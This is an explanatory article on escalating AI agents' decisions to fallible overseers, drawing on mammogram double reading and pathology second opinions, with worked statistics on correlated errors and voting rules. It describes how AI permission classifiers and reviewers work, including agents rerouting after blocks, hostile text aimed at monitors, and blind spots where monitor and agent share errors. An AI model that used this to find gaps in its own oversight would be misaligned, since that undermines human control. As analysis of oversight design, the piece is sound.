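# Escalating AI decisions to fallible overseers, with evidence from medical second opinions

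## What is an escalation chain, and how do medical second opinions resemble one?

In an escalation chain, one decision-maker judges cases and passes some or all of them to another for advice, approval or a final decision. AI developers build these chains around agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files or operating machines. The agent is the first decision-maker. It escalates a case by passing it to an overseer, which may be a stronger model, a panel of models or a person.

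An overseer may correct the first decision-maker's error (a rescue), change a right answer to a wrong one (a wrongful override), or be wrong along with the first decision-maker (a shared error). An escalation chain is worth having only if the rescues outweigh the wrongful overrides and the time and money that asking takes. Medicine has long experience with this problem because radiologists routinely read each other's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and pathologists re-examine each other's biopsy slides.

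### The parts of an AI escalation chain

Besides the two decision-makers, an escalation chain needs a trigger that determines which cases go to the overseer, a rule for what the overseer may do, and a rule for what happens if the overseer doesn't answer. Some overseers can only advise, while others can veto an action or replace the first answer with their own.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an experimental tool that lets the working model consult a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, the stronger model, or advisor, returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and never runs anything itself. Anthropic says the working model chooses when to consult the advisor, tends to do so before committing to an approach, when an error keeps coming back and before declaring a task done, and that no setting forces or caps the calls. The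 advisor reads the whole conversation, including every command and its output. The working model generally follows the advice but can depart from it, for instance when a recommended step fails. If Anthropic's servers refuse a pairing of models, the work continues without advice and the user sees no error message.

If the first decision-maker chooses when to escalate, the model that most needs help may be the least able to notice. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that language models have difficulty locating their own errors and that their stated confidence poorly matches how often they are right. They therefore had a small separate controller decide when to call the advisor. It can do so before each new instruction, when progress stalls and just before the final answer, and it relies on outward signs such as whether the latest output contained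 a recognised error. They also compared this approach with cascades, in which a stronger model takes over the answer, rather than giving advice, when a check finds the weaker model's attempt inadequate.

An automatic reviewer has more power than an advisor and less than a replacement. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes auto mode, now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions. Most file reading and most edits inside the user's working directory go ahead unreviewed, the user's own rules settle some other actions, and nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that can block the action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who becomes the next overseer in the chain. If the classifier gives no verdict, the action does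 not run, whereas an agent that gets no response from an advisor carries on.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable reviewer for Codex, the company's programming agent. The reviewer is triggered when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, the restricted part of the computer in which it works. It approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Codex treats a timeout differently from a denial, because a missing answer doesn't prove that an action is unsafe. The user can authorise one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and can deny it again.

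Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote human overseers who answer questions from driverless taxis but do not watch the cars continuously. The driving system can use or reject their answers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these people on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" if they cannot contact a person in time, typically by pulling off the road.

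On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a person in Michigan, who replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. This preliminary account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The overseer formally had only the power to advise, but the reply was in effect a wrongful override.

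The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause, and a single incident cannot give an error rate. But the incident is evidence against the assurance all seven companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The companies also refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot compare this error with the number of errors that remote answers prevented.

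### One mammogram and one biopsy

England's breast screening programme invites women every three years from about age 50 until their 71st birthday. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports that the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25, including some outside that age range, and found 19,291 cancers.

Two readers examine each mammogram. They may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If neither sees a reason to, she gets a normal result and another invitation in three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers 1,194,147 women who attended 46 English centres between 2012 and 2014. A third reader settled disagreements at 13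 of those centres, and a group of two or more readers settled them by consensus at the other 33. Some centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, to limit the number of recalls.

Double reading with an arbiter is the standard for mammograms in Europe, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. In double reading, every mammogram gets a second look, so nobody has to decide which ones need it. A case goes to the arbiter only if the two readers disagree, rather than when one of them is unsure, so a cancer that both miss never reaches the arbiter. The two readings are also not always fully separate. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems let the second reader look up the first reader's decision.

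If further tests leave a suspicious area unexplained, the next step is usually a core biopsy. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Brief Guide to Breast Cancer Pathology and Second Opinions* describes how a doctor takes a small sample of tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist has to place the sample on a scale that runs from benign tissue through atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) to invasive cancer.

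In pathology, only some cases get a second opinion. *The Driver Role of Pathologists in Endocrine Oncology* explains that the pathologist can ask for one, often because the disease is rare. The treating doctor can also ask if the diagnosis does not fit the rest of the case, and so can the patient. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) reports that about two thirds of US pathology laboratories have policies requiring second opinions in some cases, and most of these policies cover new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Pathologists in that study wanted a second opinion on 35% of readings, and their own laboratory's policy would not have required one for 71% of those.

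The slides then go to another pathologist. Elmore and colleagues simulated a process in which the diagnosis stands if the first two pathologists agree. If they disagree, a third reads the case independently and the majority prevails. If all three differ, the middle diagnosis on the scale becomes final. The simulation combined separate readings of 240 biopsies by 115 pathologists, so it leaves out the discussions that pathologists have about difficult cases in ordinary practice. Those discussions could either correct errors or spread them.

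### Measuring the result

A group of 1,000 women screened for breast cancer can illustrate the basic measures. According to the national guidance *Breast screening*, about 9 of every 1,000 women screened in England have a cancer found at screening, and about 3 more have an interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screen is due. If the programme recalls 40 of the 1,000 women, a number chosen here only for illustration, then 31 of the recalled women have no cancer, and 957 women without cancer correctly receive a normal result.

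| Measure | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women called back for tests | 40 of 1,000 = 4% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cancers flagged | 9 of 12 = 75% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer correctly passed | 957 of 988 = 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 9 of 40 = 22.5% |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed between a normal screen and the next one due | 3 per 1,000 |
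| Kappa | Agreement between two readers beyond chance (0 = chance level, 1 = complete) | 97% observed, 92.3% by chance: 0.61 |

In machine learning "recall" is another name for sensitivity. In screening it always means calling someone back.

The positive predictive value is low although specificity is high, because women without cancer outnumber women with it by about 80 to 1. The same kind of imbalance lowers the positive predictive value of any overseer that looks for rare problems. Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a miss. According to *Breast screening*, about 80% of women with interval cancers had no cancer visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% had signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% had signs that most readers would have caught. If only that last 7% count as misses, sensitivity in the example rises from 75% for the screening programme as a whole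 to almost 98% for its readers.

Kappa corrects for lucky agreement. Suppose two readers each recall 40 women and 25 of those are the same. They agree on these 25 and on the 945 whom neither recalls, which makes 97%. But two readers who each recalled 4% of women at random would already agree 92.3% of the time. Kappa is the achieved share of the possible improvement over chance:

kappa = (0.970 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.61

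The pathologists studied by Elmore and colleagues agreed on only 70.4% of paired readings, yet their kappa was nearly the same, at 0.58, because chance agreement is much rarer with four categories and a more even mix of cases. When each diagnosis incorporated second opinions, agreement rose to 79.3% and kappa to 0.71, a move from "moderate" to "good" on the scale in *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*. Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so two readers who miss the same cancers can score well. It also differs from error correlation, which measures how far two judges err on the same cases.

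### What counts as the right answer

Every measure in the table except the recall rate and kappa needs a reference standard to score the judgement against. Screening can use later diagnosis. If a woman with a normal result develops breast cancer within three years, the programme can find out and go back to her images. At least two reviewers then examine the old mammogram independently, without seeing the images taken at diagnosis. They put the case in the most serious category only if all of them would have recalled her. So even with a later diagnosis, the programme relies on expert agreement to decide whether the original readers should have seen the cancer.

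Pathologists can rarely wait in this way, because treatment follows the diagnosis and often removes the tissue in question. They usually rely on expert consensus as the standard. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how consensus was reached for the cases that Elmore and colleagues used. Three experienced breast pathologists first read each biopsy independently. When they were not unanimous, they settled the diagnosis by a modified Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching agreement. Before discussion, they agreed with each other only 75% of the time, according to *Study Looks at Accuracy of Breast Biopsy Results*. An "error" in such a study is a departure from the panel's final view, and some of these errors must be in cases where the panel initially disagreed.

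Often, neither standard is available in AI oversight. Experimenters can get around this by planting a problem themselves, so that they know the right answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Both figures are sensitivities, and the experiment gives no matching specificity. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

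Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, using only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This standard resembles an expert panel whose only member is a fallible model.

Doctors can check earlier opinions against later diagnoses because most cancers eventually become apparent. People will also notice a deleted database, but they may never discover a leaked password or a subtly wrong answer. A blocked action never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm.

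Unlike a medical image, an agent's request also comes with text that can persuade or mislead the overseer. The agent may have written this text or picked it up from a web page. Developers differ in what they let the overseer see. Anthropic strips command outputs from the requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier, so that hostile text in a file cannot manipulate the classifier directly. OpenAI shows its reviewer relevant outputs but withholds the agent's hidden reasoning.

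Doctors also differ from models in how they learn. Two radiologists may share textbooks and teachers, but each has seen different patients, whereas two models from one company may have learned from largely the same data. If one of those models oversees the other, it may miss the errors it is meant to catch. Claude Code's classifier, for example, is by default Claude Sonnet 5, which reviews the actions of another Claude model or of Sonnet 5 itself. Sowietzki and colleagues likewise paired two of Google's Gemini models.

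## When does asking a fallible expert improve the decision?

Whether an overseer is worth asking depends on how many cases it gets right and on which ones. Suppose a first decision-maker and an overseer judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and each errs on 100. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the overseer is wrong on 10% of the cases the first decision-maker got right and 10% of those it got wrong.

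| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First decision-maker right | 810 | 90 (wrongful overrides) |
| First decision-maker wrong | 90 (rescues) | 10 (shared errors) |

If the overseer's answer always replaces the first one, the 810 cases that both judge correctly stay right and the 10 shared errors stay wrong. The outcome changes only in the other 180 cases:

change in correct decisions = rescues − wrongful overrides = 90 − 90 = 0

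The chain has paid for 1,000 second opinions and reversed 180 decisions, and it still has 900 right answers.

Subtracting wrongful overrides from rescues also gives the difference between the overseer's accuracy and the first decision-maker's, because the cases both get right count equally towards each. Always adopting the overseer's answer therefore helps only if the overseer is more accurate than the first decision-maker on the cases it receives. Error correlation does not change the net effect of this rule, because it adds or removes rescues and wrongful overrides in equal numbers.

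*Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) gives a real table of this kind for two AI evaluators, an auditor and a frontier model acting as judge, which assessed the same 720 replies. Both were right on 484, only the judge on 170, only the auditor on 39 and neither on 27. Replacing the auditor's verdicts with the judge's would gain 131 correct answers (170 − 39), while escalating from the judge to the auditor would lose 131.

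### Where a gain can come from

If an overseer is better on every kind of case and costs little, it may as well decide everything. Choosing which cases to escalate matters more when the overseer is expensive, or when each judge is right on some cases that the other gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three people with the AI model Sonnet on 3,957 questions from safety-relevant tasks. The committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true of 15.5%. Always adopting the human answer would have lowered accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 62.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

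A perfect selector, which always picks the correct judge when two disagree, beats the better judge by the number of rescues or the number of wrongful overrides, whichever is smaller. In the example of 1,000 cases, it would make 90 more correct decisions. In practice, no one knows in advance which judge is right, and the selection methods that Shi and colleagues tested captured none of the available gain on average. Still, two equally accurate judges can do better together than either does alone, in three ways.

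The first decision-maker can choose to escalate only the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it has doubts about 200 of 1,000 cases, and those 200 include 60 of its 100 errors. An overseer who is right on 90% of the 200 will correct 54 of the 60 errors and override 14 of the 140 right answers, which reduces the total from 100 errors to 60. If the first decision-maker had escalated 200 cases at random, the overseer would have corrected 18 errors and introduced 18 new ones, leaving the total at 100.

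A third judge who is also right 90% of the time, independently of the first two, would correctly settle 162 of the 180 cases on which they disagree. The 18 cases the third judge gets wrong, plus the 10 that the first two both get wrong, make 28 errors in total.

Finally, one kind of error may be much worse than the other. A company that minds a deleted database far more than an unnecessary interruption can stop an action whenever either judge objects. It will have more false alarms but fewer disasters, which can be worthwhile even if total errors rise.

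### How correlation turns rescues into shared errors

All these gains shrink when the two judges err on the same cases. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and phi is their error correlation, the share of cases that both get wrong is

shared errors = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula in this form. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The other term follows from the definition of correlation. If each judge is scored 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, the covariance of the two scores is the actual overlap minus the chance overlap. Phi is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots in the formula.

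With two error rates of 10% and a phi of 0.4, shared errors rise from 1% to 4.6%:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.4 × √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.010 + 0.036 = 0.046

| Phi | Shared errors per 1,000 | Rescues available | Wrongful overrides possible | Cases on which the judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 108 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

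Both judges are right 90% of the time in every row. But at a phi of 0.4, the overseer is right on 94% of the cases that the first decision-maker got right and only 54% of those it got wrong. The same effect is known in diagnostic testing, where it weakens a second test for the people on whom doctors most need it to work. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people whom the first has cleared.

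If the judges are not equally accurate, phi cannot reach 1. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one judge errs in 10% of cases and the other in 5%. Both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in at most 5%, the better judge's whole error rate. At that limit phi is only about 0.69, even though the less accurate judge can't expose any of the better judge's errors.

An overseer also needs to be accurate, even if its errors correlate weakly with the first decision-maker's. Suppose the first decision-maker errs on 10% of cases and a developer can choose between two overseers. One has a low error correlation with the first decision-maker (phi of 0.1) but errs on 20% of cases, while the other has a higher correlation (phi of 0.4) but errs on 5%. The formula gives almost the same rate of shared errors for both, 3.2% and 3.1%, so a developer who chose the less correlated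 overseer for its diversity alone would get no more rescues. That overseer could also wrongly override 16.8% of all cases, about nine times the 1.9% for the more correlated one.

### Stopping if either objects, if both object, or by majority

An overseer who approves or blocks actions can make two kinds of error, which accuracy counts equally. A miss lets a harmful action through, and a false alarm stops a harmless one. Suppose each judge misses 10% of harmful actions and objects to 10% of harmless ones, and phi is either 0 in both groups or 0.4 in both.

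| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, phi 0.4 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, phi 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Stop if either of two objects | 1% | 4.6% | 19% | 15.4% |
| Stop only if both object | 19% | 15.4% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Stop if two of three object | 2.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 8.1% |

Suppose each judge errs in 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation (phi) of 0.4, so that both err in 4.6% of cases. If either judge can stop an action, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 4.6% of the time. A harmless action is stopped when at least one judge errs, which happens 10% + 10% − 4.6% = 15.4% of the time. If both must object to stop an action, 15.4% of harmful actions get through and 4.6% of harmless ones are stopped. Correlation makes each rule worse at preventing the type of error a developer would choose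 it to prevent, but slightly reduces the other type.

Medical statisticians call these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same trade-off for tests. Positive correlation between tests among people with the disease lowers the sensitivity of "believe the positive", and positive correlation among people without the disease raises its specificity. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a veterinary paper, applies the same arithmetic to combinations of a blood test and a test of droppings for an intestinal disease of sheep, with a covariance term in each formula for the dependence between the tests.

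Flagging a reply when either evaluator does can give very different results from requiring both to agree. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, two AI evaluators, a frontier model and an auditor, checked 720 replies for a particular behaviour. An automatic judge, whose labels served as the reference standard, found the behaviour in 225 of them. The frontier model missed 64 of these, and the auditor caught 37 of the 64, so flagging a reply when either evaluator did would have missed 27. Requiring both to flag it caught only 50.7% of the 225, but produced no false alarms among the other 495.

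Which rule is best depends on how common harmful actions are and what each error costs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and that phi is 0.4. Stopping when either judge objects gives about 5 misses and 1,525 false alarms. Requiring both to object gives about 15 misses and 455 false alarms, and a majority of three gives about 8 and 807. If the cost of the extra judge is negligible, then:

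- requiring both objections is cheapest if a miss costs less than about 48 false alarms;
- the majority is cheapest if it costs between 48 and about 202;
- stopping at any objection is cheapest above that.

If the errors were independent, the majority rule would be best over a far wider range, from 11 to 891. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would therefore often choose the majority rule when a stricter or more lenient one was better.

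Economists have studied this choice since Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which every level must approve a project with organisations in which one approval is enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to correlated errors and lets the correlation differ between good and bad cases. If judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases, unanimous approval becomes weaker evidence that a case is good.

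Li and Hai also tested the model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of common beliefs. They estimated error rates and correlations from half of the items and chose voting thresholds for the other half. Simple majority voting lost 60.25 points. A threshold that reflected the seriousness of each of the two types of error, but treated the models' errors as independent, lost 52.50. Accounting for correlation as well reduced the loss to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from weighing the seriousness of the errors, which a developer can do without measuring any correlation. The task was easier than it would be for a company whose agents meet new kinds of cases, because the answers were known and the two halves were similar.

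The majority figures in the table for correlated judges need one more assumption, because the correlation within each pair does not determine how often all three err together. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock recommendations by three language models, assumes that the chance of a right answer varies from case to case according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The judges vote independently once that chance is fixed. If each is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability

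p × (p + phi(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + phi(2p − 1)) / (1 + phi)

For p = 0.9 and a phi of 0.4, this comes to 91.9%, hence the 8.1% error rate. Other error patterns with the same phi give different results. Each pair of judges errs together on 4.6% of cases. If the third judge is also wrong on all of these cases, the majority errs on 4.6%. If the three are never all wrong together, the pairs' shared errors fall on three separate sets of cases, so the majority errs on 13.8%, which is worse than one judge alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the same point about elections. Anyone relying on a majority should therefore count how often all three judges are wrong together, since that number can't be calculated from pairwise correlations.

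### How unsure should the first decision-maker be before it escalates?

Selective escalation needs a threshold. Suppose the first decision-maker is right with probability b on a particular case, and the overseer with probability q. A wrong final answer costs L, and asking the overseer costs E in money and delay. The expected costs are:

keep the answer: (1 − b) × L

escalate: E + (1 − q) × L

Escalating is cheaper when E + (1 − q)L is less than (1 − b)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule:

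escalate if b < q − E/L

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this threshold for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. The first decision-maker should ask more readily if the overseer is reliable, if errors do serious harm, or if asking takes few resources. Even when asking takes no resources, it should decide any case itself if it is more likely than the overseer to be right.

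In the earlier example, the first decision-maker had doubts about 200 of the 1,000 cases. If it is 70% confident on each of those and 95% on each of the other 800, and both figures are accurate, it makes 60 + 40 = 100 errors. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 20 and each escalation as a loss of 1. If the overseer is right on 90% of cases, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Keeping a doubtful case gives an average loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and escalating it gives 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. The first decision-maker should therefore escalate all 200, which adds a loss of 200 but avoids 40 errors, a loss of 800.

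But 90% is the overseer's average over all cases, and doubtful cases are often hard for everyone. The overseer could be right on 95% of the 800 easy cases and only 70% of the 200 hard ones, and still average 90%. For the hard cases, the threshold for escalating is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Escalating one has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 and keeping it has an expected loss of 6, so the first decision-maker should keep it.

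| | Overseer 90% right on the hard cases | Overseer 70% right on the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation threshold | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Decision at 70% confidence | Escalate | Keep |
| Rescues if it escalates all 200 | 54 | 42 |
| Wrongful overrides if it escalates all 200 | 14 | 42 |
| Cost saved by escalating | 600 | −200 |

Escalation breaks even when the overseer is right on 75% of the hard cases. Anyone who used the overall average accuracy instead would escalate all 200 cases and lose money without reducing the total number of errors.

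The correlation between the two judges' errors over all cases can be low even when this happens. If the judges err independently within the easy group and within the hard group, they share 20 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 10 if their errors were independent overall, and phi is only 0.11. The 10 extra shared errors arise only because the same cases are hard for both judges, but they are enough to cancel the entire benefit of escalating.

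*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a general rule, which is to escalate a case if the overseer's chance of being right on it exceeds the first decision-maker's by more than the relative cost of asking. The first decision-maker's confidence is enough to choose which cases to escalate if the overseer is equally reliable on all of them, or if the overseer's advantage grows as that confidence falls. Confidence can therefore still be enough when the overseer is somewhat less reliable on hard cases, as long as the first decision-maker's reliability falls faster.

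Escalating cases when the first model has low confidence can work badly if the overseer is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a second model that is almost always right on some kinds of input and near chance on the rest. Escalating every low-confidence case will send this specialist many cases outside its speciality, where the first model's uncertain answer was better. It also wastes money when a case is so ambiguous that neither model can do better than guess.

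Shaikh treats q, the overseer's reliability, as a constant and acknowledges that this is unrealistic. In a simulation, the small model with selective escalation reached 96.0% accuracy, while the large model alone reached 90.1%. Shaikh warns readers to give this apparent advantage no weight, because the simulated large model was as reliable on hard questions as on easy ones. In Shaikh's experiment with code models, there were many tasks that both models failed. Reliability may also depend on how many cases the overseer receives, in which case each escalation changes q for the others.

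The rule also requires the first decision-maker to estimate b accurately. Shaikh proves that, at the correct threshold, poor calibration adds a cost per decision of at most L times the average gap between estimated and true confidence. With an error cost of 20, an average gap of 5 percentage points could add as much as 1 per case, the same as the cost of an escalation. The worst cases are those where the first decision-maker is confident but wrong. When Shaikh disguised 30% of the small model's simulated failures as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases it escalated fell from 47% to 37%, although more cases needed escalation. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the disguised failures look the same as successes.

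An agent can also escalate partway through a long task. Stopping early saves the cost of the remaining steps, so Shaikh adds those savings, divided by L, to the threshold. But another step may reveal whether the agent is on the right track, and this simple threshold leaves out the value of waiting to find out. In the simulation, the small model using this threshold handed over 62% of questions after the first token (a word or word fragment) of its answer. With a rule that included the value of waiting, it escalated 40% in all, at lower cost and with higher accuracy.

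### Larger panels and the effective number of votes

The usual argument for asking many judges is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. The theorem applies to a group whose members vote independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and who all have the same probability, above one half, of being right. As an odd-numbered group grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, and the chance of that approaches certainty. If each member is right 90% of the time, the majority is right in 97.2% of cases in a group of three, 99.1% in a group of five and 99.9% in a group of nine.

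Judges can fail to be independent without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts and shared methods. For example, a lying witness who seems honest will mislead most of a jury, even if the jurors vote in secret. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors are independent, which may well be true if we consider only cases with the same common causes. But the theorem also assumes that each juror is right more often than wrong. In cases with a convincing liar, each juror is probably wrong more often than right, and a larger jury then makes a wrong verdict more likely.

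Correlation therefore limits how far adding judges can reduce the error rate. In Zhang's model, with each judge right 90% of the time and a phi of 0.4, one judge errs on 10% of cases and a majority of three errs on 8.1%. Extending the model to an unlimited number of judges lowers the error rate only to about 6.4%, so the possible improvement is small, and the first two added judges provide about half of it. Li and Hai find a similar limit with a different model of dependence. A majority can still be more accurate than its average member, as the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992, but *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes that in Ladha's analysis the majority's advantage declines as correlation increases.

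The statistician Leslie Kish worked on a similar problem in surveys. People in the same village tend to give similar answers, so interviewing 20 of them yields less information than interviewing 20 people from across a country. Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, measure how much this clustering inflates the uncertainty of a result. For k judges with the same error rate and an average correlation of phi, the variance of their total number of errors is 1 + (k − 1) × phi times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing the number of judges by that factor gives the effective number of votes:

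effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies this formula to panels of language models that grade other models' answers.

| Judges | Phi 0.1 | Phi 0.4 | Phi 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/phi, however many vote. An unlimited panel with a phi of 0.4 would carry only as much information as three judges with a phi of 0.1. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) reaches the same limit for large collections of classifiers, and finds that at a correlation of 0.7 voting often fails to reduce the error rate.

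The formula describes the spread of the vote count and does not measure accuracy. The three judges have 1.7 effective votes wherever their majority's error rate falls between 4.6% and 13.8%. The formula also averages the pairwise correlations, so a panel with two near-copies and one very different member can have the same score as a panel of three moderately similar members.

### What agreement conceals

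Members of a reliable panel often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, there will be at least two on each side in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. A user who took every split as a sign of failure would therefore distrust a very reliable panel.

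Unanimity can mislead in the opposite direction, because the votes look the same whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. Three independent judges with 90% accuracy are wrong in about 0.14% of their unanimous verdicts. In Zhang's model with a phi of 0.4, the figure is 3.4%, about 25 times as high. As Sasahara and colleagues note, people often treat correlated signals as independent, and will then trust a unanimous panel too much.

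When two judges' errors are correlated, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is less trustworthy. With independent errors, they agree on 820 of 1,000 cases and are wrong on 10 of those. With errors correlated at a phi of 0.4, they agree on 892 and are wrong on 46. The correlated pair looks better to a manager who tracks only how often the judges disagree, because it sends 108 cases to arbitration instead of 180. Gorbett and colleagues call these shared errors the blind spot of oversight that relies on disagreement.

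Those 108 cases are also harder for the arbiter if the arbiter's errors correlate with those of the first two judges. In Zhang's model, a third judge who is right on 90% of all cases is right on only about 67% of the disagreements. The chain then makes 81 errors, 35 by the arbiter and 46 where the first two judges agreed on the wrong answer. An arbiter who is never wrong would remove only the 35. The other 46 never reach an arbiter who sees only disagreements, just as a cancer that both readers miss never reaches arbitration.

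## What do second opinions in pathology correct, and what do they leave wrong?

A second opinion on every breast biopsy would remove about a quarter of pathologists' errors, according to a simulation based on a large American experiment, the Breast Pathology Study. More than half of the remaining errors would concern atypia, the category between benign tissue and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS).

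*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) reports 6,900 readings by 115 pathologists recruited from eight US states, who each read 60 of the study's 240 biopsies. The pathologists saw one slide per biopsy, knew only the woman's age and the biopsy type, and worked alone without a time limit. The researchers scored every reading against the consensus of their three-member expert panel.

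| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Same as panel | Less severe than panel | More severe than panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,070 | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 663 | 96% | 4% | – |
| All | 6,900 | 75.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% |

Atypia accounts for 30% of the readings and 63% of the errors. The researchers deliberately included far more atypia and DCIS than pathologists normally see, so the overall error rate of 24.7% does not describe everyday practice. A later analysis adjusted the results to the mix of diagnoses among US women aged 50 to 59 and estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses. But the panel would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses and would change 54% of them to a milder diagnosis.

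### How the simulation combined readings

In their 2016 simulation, Elmore and colleagues grouped the pathologists who had read each biopsy into every possible trio of first, second and third readers. A biopsy with 29 readers has 29 × 28 × 27 = 21,924 trios, and the 240 biopsies together have 5,145,480. The final diagnosis was the one at least two of the three readers gave, or the middle one if all three differed. Using every trio, rather than picking one third reader at random, weights agreements and disagreements correctly.

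The 2015 study reported the individual diagnoses for four slides, one from each category. Applying the simulation's rule to these counts gives the last column below.

| Panel's diagnosis | Benign | Atypia | DCIS | Invasive | Right, one reader | Right, with second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 19 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 70% | 80% |
| Atypia | 9 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 48% | 67% |
| DCIS | 2 | 2 | 23 | 3 | 77% | 94% |
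| Invasive cancer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 97% | 100% |

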